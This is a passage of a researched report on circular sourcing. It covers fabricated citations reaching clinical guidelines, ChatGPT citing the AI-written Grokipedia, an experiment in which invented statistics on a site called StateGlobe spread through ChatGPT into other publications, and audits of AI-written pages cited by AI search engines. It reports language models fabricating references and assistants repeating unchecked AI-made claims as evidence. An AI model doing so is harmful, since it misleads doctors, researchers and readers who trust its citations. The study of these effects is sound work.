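Some fabricated references then enter the databases that people use to check citations. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has seen only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. A researcher who looks up a suspicious title may be falsely reassured by one of these entries, which exists only because somebody cited the title. Zhao and colleagues' own audit had the same weakness, because it accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so a fabrication that spread widely enough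 would have passed. If an AI wrote the original reference, an assistant that relied on the entry would complete a loop, though no saved answer shows this happening.

Doctors rely most on clinical guidelines, which draw on systematic reviews. Topaz said in Columbia's announcement that some of the fabricated citations already appear in systematic reviews. In a MedPage Today interview reposted by Awesome Capital's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2026), he said his team was now finding them in guidelines too. Neither account names a review or guideline, so readers can't look up what those references supported and can only infer that a treatment recommendation rests on a study nobody wrote.

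Clinical guidelines also cite other kinds of unsound papers. Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, searched 20,553 guidelines for retracted papers. They found 179 that had cited a paper within five years after its retraction and 107 that had cited one more than five years after. They read a sample of 42 of these citations by hand. Two were critical of the paper, and none mentioned the retraction. Guidelines also cite papers from the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a suspected paper mill, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026). In both cases the cited papers exist, and guideline writers could have read them.

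Fabricated references have reached documents meant to inform policy. Retraction Watch found at least 14 in a World Bank paper on obesity trends, and Zhao and colleagues cite a news report in Science about false citations in a US government report on children's health.

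## Two AI-written reference sites that assistants cite

ChatGPT has drawn on two reference sites written entirely by language models, Grokipedia and StateGlobe. Grokipedia is an online encyclopaedia that Elon Musk's AI company xAI launched on 27 October 2025, with 885,279 entries written by its chatbot, Grok. StateGlobe is a site of marketing statistics that a researcher had a model make up in March 2026 to see which AI systems would use them.

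### Grokipedia in ChatGPT's answers

In January 2026 the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, just over a dozen questions. The answers cited Grokipedia nine times, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*. The model cited it on subjects such as Iran's political institutions and the Basij, an Iranian paramilitary force. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* also lists the Iranian government's ties to the phone company MTN-Irancell and the career of Richard Evans, a British historian who gave expert evidence in a libel trial about Holocaust denial. The model did not cite Grokipedia when the Guardian asked about the HIV/AIDS epidemic, the January 6 insurrection or alleged media bias against Donald Trump, according to Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End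 Near?*

This looks like the effect of a data void. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect with propaganda. On subjects with little mainstream coverage, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of the 128 answers counted for each model.

But a data void can't fully explain why ChatGPT cited Grokipedia, because Wikipedia covers Evans and Iran's institutions too. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 Faces Questions Over Grokipedia Citations in Responses* reported that some of ChatGPT's claims even looked stronger than Wikipedia's versions of them. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, found in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* that ChatGPT seemed relatively reluctant to cite Wikipedia but not Grokipedia. Length may also matter, since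 many Grokipedia entries are several times longer than Wikipedia's, which gives a search system more passages to match with a narrow question.

The Guardian's test is good evidence that ChatGPT cited the site, but weak evidence of how often it does. The test found nine citations in a dozen or so queries, but journalists chose the questions, so ordinary users would not see that rate. News reports of the test all rely on the Guardian, so they count as one source. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's web search draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints. That range helps only if the sources are independent, and Grokipedia and Wikipedia are often not independent of each other.

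### Two per cent of answers, far less of the citations

Webtree Online reported that Ahrefs found Grokipedia cited in more than 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts, or 1.9% of the answers. Profound, a company that tracks how often AI systems mention brands, put the site at 0.01 to 0.02% of all citations. Much of this roughly hundredfold gap arises because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of citations.

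Suppose 1,000 answers contain ten citations each, and 19 of the answers include one link to Grokipedia. The site then appears in 1.9% of answers but accounts for only 19 of 10,000 citations, or 0.19%. That is still roughly ten to twenty times Profound's figure. The difference in counting would explain the whole gap only if the average answer had between 100 and 200 citations, far more than ChatGPT normally gives. The rest of the gap must come from the samples. The two companies used different prompts, perhaps in different months, and a set with many narrow factual questions would turn up Grokipedia more often. Both figures can be right, but neither can be converted into the other.

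The share of answers is a better measure of how likely a reader is to encounter the site, because one link is enough to influence an answer. The share of citations is better for judging the site's weight among all the sources an assistant uses. A site with a negligible share of citations can still appear in one answer in fifty.

The 263,000 answers cited about 95,000 different Grokipedia pages, or fewer than three answers per page on average. The citations were therefore spread across many entries, which fits the Guardian's finding about obscure questions. Correcting a few prominent entries would do little for users whose questions lead to other pages.

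How the numbers have changed since then is less clear. The marketing agency Stan Ventures reported that Grokipedia's estimated monthly visits from search engines fell from 1.16 million in February 2026 to under 210,000 in April. It says that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews also cut back on citing the site. The visit figures can't show that, because they estimate clicks from search results rather than citations in AI answers. StateGlobe, for example, lost most of its visibility on Google but continued to attract ChatGPT. The claim about AI Overviews is at least plausible, since Ahrefs found that Grokipedia struggled to get cited there.

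### Why agreement with Wikipedia is often not corroboration

A reader who doubts a Grokipedia entry will probably look at Wikipedia next. If the two agree, it may be because one was copied from the other.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 99.8% of Grokipedia in the three days after its launch and compared each entry with the Wikipedia article of the same title. They split the texts into overlapping passages of 250 tokens (words or parts of words) and scored how similar the passages were in meaning, with 1 meaning practically the same content. About 56% of entries had a footer stating that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. These scored 0.90 on average, and the others scored 0.77.

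A score of 0.77 does not prove copying, since two independent articles about the same power station will also resemble each other. Identical wording is better evidence. The two encyclopaedias' entries on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India both contain the error "Commissioned on 1996", and Grokipedia's entry has no footer crediting Wikipedia. The shared error shows that text was copied, so a missing footer does not mean an entry was written independently.

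Grokipedia's references also rarely link to Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found only 445 links to Wikipedia and its sister sites, about one in every 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations. An assistant that retrieves a passage from the middle of an adapted entry gets neither the footer nor a link, so it has no record that the text came from Wikipedia. Similarity to Wikipedia was highest in the opening passages and declined further down, so a reader who compares only the introductions will see the most agreement where it is least likely to be independent confirmation.

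Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, found that many entries were almost entirely lifted from Wikipedia, and that the sourcing was weaker where they differed. Differences between the two sites are therefore more informative than matches, because they show that Grok changed something. The average similarity was 0.73 on subjects that Wikipedia's editors class as controversial and 0.82 on the rest.

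### Grok's answers as Grokipedia's sources

Triedman and Mantzarlis also examined what Grokipedia cites. Wikipedia's editors keep a list that grades frequently discussed sources, and the researchers applied it to both sites.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
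| Entries with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia's entries included 42 citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 to the conspiracy site InfoWars, while Wikipedia's had none. The ninefold gap in the bottom row exaggerates how much less careful Grokipedia is, because it has about twice as many citations in total. The source ratings also favour Wikipedia, whose own editors wrote them, and one of the researchers works part-time for the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with ratings compiled by outside scholars and got a similar result. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources on either site.

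Their most important finding for circular sourcing, though a small one, is that Grokipedia contained 1,050 links to conversations that users of the social network X had held with Grok and then shared publicly. In one of these, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grok's long reply mentioned the food contamination scandal of 1999 and ended by calling the dirt partly solid and partly speculative. Grokipedia's entry on Verhofstadt says he took office in the aftermath of that scandal, and cites the conversation.

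Here an AI's answer was made public, and an AI writing a reference entry then cited it for the same claim. The sourcing was circular, but it did not spread an error, because the scandal was real. Triedman and Mantzarlis called the pattern "LLM auto-citogenesis". The link leads to a chatbot's reply to a leading question, and the entry does not mention the question.

About one Grokipedia citation in 40,000 links to such a conversation, going by the researchers' totals, so the practice was rare at launch. The count misses any AI-written text on other websites, because their addresses don't show that the text is AI-written. Nobody has traced a false claim around the same route.

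### Thousands of pages of invented statistics

Metehan Yesilyurt studies AI search at Peec AI, which describes itself as a marketing platform for AI search. In March 2026 he bought a new web address and filled the site with statistics on subjects such as online marketing and web technology. *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026) explains that a program combined 300 topics with 200 countries and asked a language model for a page on each pair. Each page had five key statistics, three paragraphs of analysis and two questions with answers. Yesilyurt asked the model for 2026 projections based on industry trends but gave it no data.

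Yesilyurt's accounts don't agree on the scale. In March he described 60,000 pages, written by GPT-4.1 nano in under 30 minutes for less than $10. *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises his October account, which describes about 50,000 pages, written by GPT-4.1 in a day, and a total cost of about $50. That cost includes 15,000 list articles that he added later, which might explain why it is higher but not why there are fewer pages. *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (Yesilyurt, 2026) gives the number of statistics as 50,000, although five per page would make about 250,000.

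He calls every figure deliberately false, though it would be more accurate to call them unchecked, since a few may be close to the truth by luck. The model did produce these numbers. Nobody could establish that a model produced the Pennsylvania rule or the Twigg citation, and in the Fudan experiment the researchers told the model what to make up.

Yesilyurt put a notice on the home page telling human visitors that the site was an AI experiment, but he encoded it so that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, would not read it. He wanted to keep OpenAI's crawler from discounting the content. Because assistants never received the warning, they could hardly pass it on, so the experiment shows less about how they treat an openly labelled AI site. Cornelißen reports that the site is still online and now has a notice.

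### What the fetches show

OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot builds the search index, and ChatGPT-User opens pages while ChatGPT is answering a question. GPTBot made more than 29,000 requests to StateGlobe in its first 12 hours. In a three-hour sample soon afterwards, Yesilyurt logged over 5,200 requests from GPTBot, 94 from OAI-SearchBot and one from ChatGPT-User. This early traffic was nearly all for training, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT told people, but a later model may have learned some of the site's figures.

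Google indexed almost the whole site within a week, but two updates to its ranking system then sharply cut the site's visibility. By October most pages appeared in only 5 to 20 searches. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's use of the site had grown, and ChatGPT-User opened StateGlobe pages about 72,000 times in 30 days.

ChatGPT can open several pages to answer one question and cite only some of them. Ahrefs analysed 1.4 million ChatGPT prompts and found that ChatGPT cited only about half of the pages it retrieved. Halving the 72,000 fetches would not give a reliable citation count, though, because Ahrefs also counted pages that appeared in search results but that ChatGPT probably never opened. Without the total number of pages ChatGPT opened that month, it is also unclear whether 72,000 is a large or tiny share.

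Fetch counts can also be wrong, since any program can use a crawler's name. Search Engine Journal published a site owner's check of 799 requests made under Googlebot's name, of which 107 were real. In March, Yesilyurt addressed this problem by checking the IP address behind each request against OpenAI's published list. The 72,000 figure comes from the traffic records of Cloudflare, which hosts the site.

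Better evidence comes from Google Analytics, which has recorded more than 10,000 visitors from ChatGPT since March. Such a visit normally means that ChatGPT displayed a link and somebody clicked it. Most people don't click, so the number of answers with a link was probably higher. But a visit doesn't show which figure the answer repeated or whether ChatGPT expressed doubt about it.

| Measure | What it counts | Reported figure |
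|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | Answers with at least one link to the site | Grokipedia, 1.9% (Ahrefs) |
| Share of citations | Links to the site among all links | Grokipedia, 0.01 to 0.02% (Profound) |
| Page fetches | Times the assistant opened a page | StateGlobe, 72,000 in 30 days (Yesilyurt) |
| Referred visits | Clicks from an answer to the site | StateGlobe, over 10,000 in seven months (Yesilyurt) |

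Every number in the table comes from a company that sells services to businesses hoping to appear in AI answers. Cornelißen points out that Peec AI's report on the experiment ends with advice on preparing genuine statistics for language models. A striking result helps promote that advice. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check them. Yesilyurt also examined only ChatGPT.

### From ChatGPT to a bank's research note

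More than 330 other websites link to StateGlobe, including those of Shopify, DHL and Bluehost. Yesilyurt says its figures have also appeared in an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic paper, an Indian business publication and a report by a Canadian community of influencers. Cornelißen notes that he doesn't identify the paper or the research note, so readers can't check which figures they used or what they used them for.

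According to Yesilyurt's analysis, ChatGPT did the most to spread the numbers. The traffic makes this likely for the later months, when the site had almost vanished from Google. Some writers could have found the site through Google in its first weeks, or copied the numbers from a page that had already copied them. Confirming how the numbers spread would require asking the writers or seeing their chat records.

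Yesilyurt calls the process citation laundering, the term Mixon used for invented court cases. His figures were easy to launder because a statistic still looks authoritative without its context. A reader of the bank's note sees a percentage, a country and a year, but nothing that identifies the page they came from. "Every citation made it look more trustworthy", Yesilyurt wrote.

People who quoted the site could easily have checked for a source. A genuine statistic comes from a survey or set of records, and it is possible to find out who collected the data, when and how. StateGlobe had no such source, and a second page repeating the number would not have supplied one.

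### How far round the loop each site went

| Link | Grokipedia | StateGlobe |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Grok wrote or adapted the text, but some errors may come from Wikipedia or from age | GPT-4.1 or its smaller version made up the figures |
| Publication | Certain | Certain |
| Repetition | The Guardian saw ChatGPT cite the site and repeat its claims | Likely from the clicks and from the published copies |
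| Return | Grokipedia cited Grok's own answers, in one traced case for a true claim | Figures reached other publications, but nobody has reported an assistant citing those as evidence |

The start of the loop is clearer for StateGlobe, while the end, where an assistant cites the material, is clearer for Grokipedia. If an assistant cited the Qatari research note for one of the invented percentages, that would complete a loop from a known AI error. This is a real risk because a bank's note would probably look like a better source than StateGlobe. Yesilyurt could test whether assistants do this, since he knows which numbers to look for and which documents contain them.

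The two sites also produce different kinds of false corroboration. A false figure on StateGlobe at first had only one source, and it seemed better confirmed as others copied it. Grokipedia offered false corroboration from launch, because hundreds of thousands of its entries already agreed with the articles Grok had adapted them from.

### The case for AI-written reference text

An AI-written entry that closely follows a good Wikipedia article will be about as accurate as that article, and it may be easier to read. Triedman and Mantzarlis give the example of the Canadian actress Ellen David. Wikipedia described her career in one long sentence of film titles, while Grokipedia offered a readable summary with a table of roles. Tom's Guide's *I pitted Wikipedia against Elon Musk’s new Grokipedia* preferred Grokipedia on a question about recent developments in a war, because its entry prominently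 covered the October 2025 ceasefire.

The same review compared the two entries on the signs of generalised anxiety disorder. Grokipedia paraphrased much of the same material in smoother sentences with fewer citations. This comparison covered style, not medical accuracy, and having fewer citations would make it harder for a patient or doctor to verify a symptom. There appears to be no systematic test of Grokipedia's medical entries, so their accuracy is unknown.

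Researchers disagree about readability and seem to disagree about sources. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources* that a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences found Grokipedia's articles longer, less readable and with fewer sources than Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted twice as many sources in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Both findings could be right if the later Proceedings study measured sources relative to length, because an article with twice the citations but several times as much text has fewer citations per sentence.

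Even StateGlobe's design would be useful with real data. Few people would want to write clear pages on 200 countries by hand, but a model could write them from official statistics and link every number to the office that published it, so a reader could check any figure in a minute.

An accurate copy still needs updating. Grokipedia accepted no edits for more than five months, starting in April 2026. After edits resumed, Mantzarlis checked its entries on ten countries for Silverman's *Briefing* (2026), a newsletter from the investigative site Indicator. All ten countries had changed leadership during the pause, and Grokipedia named the wrong head of government for eight of them. In October it still listed Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July and Wikipedia's editors had updated their article the same day. The outdated entries had been correct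 when Grok wrote them. Court rules, drug warnings and reporting thresholds also change on specific dates, so an assistant that retrieves an outdated version will cite a real page that is no longer correct.

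## How many of the sources cited by AI search engines are AI-written

xAI and Yesilyurt both announced that a language model had written their sites. Few publishers do this, so a researcher who wants to know how much AI-written text reaches people through AI search has to collect the cited pages and judge them by their wording. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit released in May, did this for ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The two Northwestern University researchers concluded that about 16% of the cited pages they could read were AI-written.

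### From 712 questions to 19,154 pages

Allaham and Diakopoulos used questions that people had really asked. They took 257 on health and 175 on politics from Search Arena, a public collection of conversations with AI search tools from spring 2025. Search Arena had no suitable questions on the environment, so they added 280 that users had asked a climate chatbot in 2023. They kept only English questions and dropped those about countries other than the United States.

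A program then typed each question into each engine's ordinary web page and saved the links in the answer. This was better than querying the models through their APIs. *Sources of Truth* (2026), a later audit of mental health answers, sent the same prompts both ways. ChatGPT's English answers cited 641 different domains, while OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, queried through the API, cited 21.

The engines gave 2,848 answers, of which 252 had no citations. The others linked to 26,266 different web addresses, and the researchers extracted text from 19,154 of them, or 73%. The rest included PDFs, videos and pages that no longer existed. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, labelled 2,916 of the readable pages "Highly Likely AI", 140 "Likely AI" and 283 "Possibly AI". Allaham and Diakopoulos counted the first two groups as AI-written, for a total of 3,056.

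| Engine | Pages cited | Judged AI-written | Published share | Share of its health pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 6,007 | 1,614 | 27.8% | 32% |
| Gemini | 5,637 | 782 | 14.7% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 5,168 | 472 | 9.4% | 12% |
| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 765 | 7.3% | 6% |

The last column shows each engine's AI-written health pages as a share of all the health pages it cited. The paper's own breakdown by topic lists only 7.6% for Copilot on health because it divides by the health pages cited by all four engines combined.

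The shares for individual engines also have a different base from the overall 16%, which is a share of readable pages only. ChatGPT's 7.3% is 765 of all 10,453 pages it cited, readable or not. The same calculation for the other three engines gives results within a percentage point of their published shares. If 73% of each engine's cited pages were readable, the AI-written share of readable pages would be about 37% for Copilot, 19% for Gemini, 13% for Perplexity and 10% for ChatGPT, which leaves their order unchanged.

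ChatGPT's share of AI-written sources is low partly because it cites so many pages. It cited nearly 15 pages per answer and Gemini about eight, but each cited just over one AI-written page per answer. Copilot cited more than two AI-written pages. The audit does not report what share of answers cited at least one AI-written source.

### Slips in the paper

Several statements in the paper conflict with its own numbers. The introduction says that answers about the environment had the highest proportion of AI-written sources. They had the highest count, at 1,633 pages, but this was 13.3% of the environmental sources, compared with 16.3% (1,408 pages) for health and 11% (592 pages) for politics.

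One passage swaps the question counts for politics and health, listing 257 for politics and 175 for health. The per-question averages in the paper's tables work only if health had 257. A summary table also swaps the totals for Gemini and Perplexity. The table above follows the more detailed breakdown, which fits the published shares better. Near the end, the paper says that "approximately one in five" cited sources was AI-written, although 16% is closer to one in six.

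This doesn't change the count of 3,056 pages, but anyone who quoted only the introduction would name the wrong topic as the worst, and health is the topic that matters most to doctors and patients.

### Where the AI-written pages come from

The 25 most cited sites, led by Wikipedia and PubMed Central, received 23.8% of all citations but supplied few of the AI-written pages. The paper puts their share of those pages at 2.9%, but its list of sites shows that four of them alone supplied 132, or 4.3%, so the true figure is a little higher. Pangram flagged 15 of 1,180 Wikipedia pages and 44 of 1,078 PubMed Central pages as AI-written.

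Most of the AI-written pages were spread across many sites that the engines cited once or twice each. Of the 6,258 sites with readable pages, 1,754 had at least one AI-written page, and two-thirds of those had exactly one. The 35 sites with the most AI-written pages supplied only a quarter of the total, so a blocklist of those sites would miss most of them.

Some sites appeared to be AI-written throughout. Pangram flagged all 62 cited pages from iere.org, all 41 from biologyinsights.com and all 13 from medshun.com. The list counts five parts of sustainability-directory.com (climate, pollution, lifestyle, energy and news) as separate sites, and Pangram flagged all 99 of their cited pages. A reader who found the same statement on three of those five sites would be relying on a single publisher.

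Another site in the list, factually.co, calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" on its home page. Copilot cited it 21 times in answers about politics, more than any other site with AI-written pages. If the cited pages are that tool's answers, Copilot was using another AI's answers as sources. This would be part of the loop, but there is no evidence that the pages contained an error or that Copilot repeated one. Allaham and Diakopoulos also checked 200 flagged pages by hand for a notice that AI had been used, and found none.

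### How good the detector is

Pangram is a neural network trained on many human-written and AI-written texts. It scores a text by its wording, without access to drafts or editing history. Before relying on it, Allaham and Diakopoulos compared it with another detector, GPTZero, on two sets of texts.

The constructed set had 200 human texts from before 2022 (research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles) and 200 AI texts. Recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote the AI texts from a one-line prompt that supplied the first four words. Both detectors classified all 400 correctly. The test was easy because nobody had edited or tried to disguise the AI texts. Epoch AI, a research group, got the same result with a June 2026 version of Pangram, which caught all 297 texts that models had written from a basic prompt. When the models imitated a particular author's style,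 Pangram missed 10% of the texts overall and 25% of the scientific ones.

For the other set, Allaham and Diakopoulos took 105 articles from the open web, 15 recent ones from each of seven websites that journalists had reported to be AI-generated. Pangram called 58 of them AI, 17 mixed and 30 human. The researchers counted 14 of the mixed articles as AI, which left Pangram with 33 misses (31.4%), compared with 32 for GPTZero. They chose Pangram because a higher miss rate would give a more cautious estimate, but the difference was one article.

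The 31% miss rate rests on the assumption that AI wrote all 105 articles, which could not be confirmed. If people wrote some of them, Pangram did better than the figure suggests. But the audit applied a stricter rule than the test, because it left out "Possibly AI" pages. If none of the 17 mixed articles had counted as detected, the miss rate would have been 45%.

Miss rates also vary with the model that wrote the text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite research abstracts from before ChatGPT. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Its miss rate was highest in the health sciences, at 45.2%. The exact rates may not apply to the audit, because they come from version 3.3.2 and the audit's labels match those listed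 for Pangram in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which used version 2.

False alarms on purely human text are much rarer. Pangram flagged one of the 5,000 original abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno gave it and none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages. The best evidence for web pages comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), in which Pangram version 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages archived before 2022.

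### Why 16% may be too low, or too high

Allaham and Diakopoulos call their result a lower bound because Pangram misses some AI text and because they left out the doubtful pages. If a detector makes no false alarms, the true share is the flagged share divided by the proportion of AI texts it catches. Pangram flagged 16%, so the true share would be about 23% if Pangram catches 68.6% of AI texts, or 29% if it catches 55%, the rate under the strictest reading of the test. Both estimates depend on Pangram doing as well on health and climate pages as on the seven junk news sites in the test.

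Leaving out the 283 "Possibly AI" pages was sensible. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT rose sharply if mixed labels counted as AI. Including the pages would have raised the share only from 16% to 17.4%.

A larger uncertainty works in the opposite direction. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of published abstracts. The facts and arguments were still the scientists' own, but Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. It flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

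If one cited page in ten were a person's work polished by AI, then at a rate of 64%, such pages alone would account for 6.4 of the 16 percentage points. Some of the flagged papers in PubMed Central may well be of this kind. So may some pages on the United Nations Development Programme's climate site, where Pangram put 58 of 78 pages in its two uncertain categories, "Likely AI" and "Possibly AI". Allaham and Diakopoulos counted 12 of those 58 as AI-written.

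Nakajima and Mizuno count it as an error when Pangram fails to flag an AI rewrite of human work, whereas Karr and colleagues worry about the harm when it does flag one. Both positions are reasonable for journals and universities, which want to know who did the writing. For circular sourcing, it matters more who supplied the claim, and a score based on wording can't show that. A doctor's article may be an independent source even if a chatbot polished it, while a person's careful paraphrase of a chatbot's answer is not.

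The audit may also miscount translated pages. Pangram listed detecting AI translation as future work when it released version 3.3, and Las Vergnas (2026) notes in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* that the version 4.1 documentation puts AI translations out of scope. If Pangram flags a human-written article because software translated it, the audit's share of AI-written sources is too high, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

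If none of the 7,112 pages that the researchers couldn't read was AI-written, 11.6% of all cited pages would be AI-written. That is the minimum share, provided the flagged pages really are AI-written. The 16% is a lower bound on the share of readable pages that contain AI wording, but not on the share of pages whose claims came from an AI.

### The web as a baseline

The share of cited sources that are AI-written is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the web as a whole is AI-written. Visokay and colleagues estimated this from 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, using two detectors and correcting for the errors of each. They estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of all pages, and 32.8% of English-only pages, contained text that AI had written or edited.

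*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that only 10% of English pages in the same archive were AI-written a month earlier. The study reported the share that one detector flagged, without correcting for AI-written pages it missed. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, on which detectors work badly. These differences probably explain part of the threefold gap, but hardly all of it.

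Whether AI search engines seem to cite AI-written pages more or less often than chance depends on the baseline. The audit's 16% is above Pew's 10%, and neither figure is corrected for missed AI-written pages, which suggests that the engines cite such pages more often than chance. But if the audit's figure is corrected to 23%, it is below Visokay and colleagues' 32.8%, which suggests that they cite them less often. Part of this second gap is due to timing, because the English share was rising by nearly 11 percentage points a year and the audit came out in May.

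The age of a page also matters. Over a third of the English pages that Pew Research Center could date to after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI writing. Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, so these are not a random sample of new pages. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, has studied newly published articles separately. A search engine that favors recent pages would cite more AI text than one that ignores dates, even if it did not favor AI writing.

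The baseline rate of AI text on the web helps explain the long tail of cited sources. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by how well other important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group and 11.6% in the most connected, and the difference remained after they adjusted for language, length and type of domain. An engine that draws on thousands of obscure sites will therefore find more AI writing there than on Wikipedia.

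The share varied even more by type of domain. It was 29.5% on .com pages, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Courts, regulators and health agencies use government sites to publish much of what lawyers, doctors and compliance staff need. Companies that explain those documents to customers, as Paxton did with its list of state requirements, mostly publish on .com sites.

### Accuracy, copying and the law

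Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the AI-written pages were accurate, and they say such pages aren't necessarily of low quality. Later audits have examined accuracy, but not whether the sources were AI-written. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google and found inaccurate or misleading information in its AI Overviews about a fifth of the time. The cited pages often only weakly supported the statements attached to them, especially on more complex questions.

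The quality of the sources had only a small effect on the answers in that study. Answers scored slightly higher when their cited pages did well on one standard for health websites, and slightly lower when the pages did better on another, which covers how a page documents its authorship. Replacing AI-written sources might therefore not by itself make answers much more accurate. But neither standard measures whether a page is true, so the result doesn't show that false pages are harmless.

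A cited page may have had little influence on the answer, as with Perplexity's links to the Fudan team's planted pages. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave several models the same search results. Depending on the model, they answered between 2.6% and 76% of questions using only the short extracts in those results, without opening any page. Answers based only on extracts had unfaithful citations 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the model opened and cited a page. The Northwestern audit assessed whole pages, but an engine may have used only two lines of a page, or none of it.

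Allaham and Diakopoulos also did not compare the cited pages with one another, so their audit can't show how many were copies. Based on their totals, at most 999 of the 26,266 addresses came from more than one engine. Someone who asks a second engine the same question will therefore usually get different links, but the linked pages may not be independent of each other.

The audit has no legal or compliance questions, and no comparable audit appears to include any. Search Arena has questions seeking legal advice, which Allaham and Diakopoulos left out because they were studying other topics. A researcher could start with those questions. The results might differ greatly from the health results, where engines can cite PubMed Central and several government agencies. Engines have few pages to cite on a county filing rule, so it would be more useful to know how many vendors' blogs copied one another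 than how many were written by AI.

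## What happens to search rankings when AI-written pages fill the index

A search system might return AI-written pages in proportion to their share of the web, or it might rank them above comparable human writing and so give them a larger share of the results. Counting the AI-written pages that assistants cite doesn't show which is happening. Search companies publish little about how they rank pages, so researchers have built small artificial indexes, added AI-written pages and measured which pages ranked highest.

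### Twenty rounds of added pages

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, ran one such experiment at Naver, a South Korean internet company with its own search engine. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a public collection for training and testing search systems, and fetched ten pages for each question through Google. They then had OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano write 20 more pages per question and added one per round. After 20 rounds, each question had 30 pages, two-thirds of them AI-written.

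A ranker chose the ten best pages from the pool, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them with citations. The researchers compared two rankers. BM25, a long-established keyword formula, scores a page by how often it uses the query's words and gives rare words more weight. The other was GPT-5-nano itself, which ordered the pages by relevance. The two did about equally well on the original pages alone.

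Yu and colleagues measured the spread of AI text with three rates, each the AI-written share of a set of pages. The pool contamination rate covers all the pages available for a question, the exposure contamination rate covers the top ten results, and the citation contamination rate covers the pages the answer cites.

In the search-optimised condition, GPT-5-nano acted as a search-engine optimisation specialist. Each page it wrote combined a random selection of the ten originals and included distinctive keywords from them.

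| Ranker | AI share of pool | AI share of top ten | AI share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword (BM25) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Keyword (BM25) | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
| Keyword (BM25) | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| Keyword (BM25) | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| Language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Language model | 33% | 45% | 53% | 70.2% |
| Language model | 50% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
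| Language model | 67% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

The paper sometimes overstates these results. It puts the final exposure rate above 80% for both rankers, but the language model's was 79.98%. It describes the language model's rate as consistently higher than BM25's, although the language model's was lower by the last round. It describes "nearly all" of the retrieved evidence as synthetic, when the figure was about 80%. These slips don't affect the main finding.

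In the last round, the top ten held about eight of the 20 AI-written pages and two of the ten originals, so an AI-written page was about twice as likely to appear there. When the pool was evenly split, the language-model ranker put 76% of the AI-written pages and 24% of the originals in the top ten.

The experiment doesn't show that AI authorship caused this advantage. A page written by a person who had read the same ten pages and worked in the same keywords might have ranked just as well, but the experiment included no such pages for comparison. The researchers also didn't check whether the pages from Google were themselves AI-written, so the AI share at the start was probably above zero.

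### Why the answers stayed accurate

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, compared every page with the known answer and judged 67% of the AI-written pages correct, against 52% of the original pages they displaced. The gap is not very surprising, because a page that blends several sources has more chances to include the right answer than any one of them, and GPT-5-nano may have added some information from its training.

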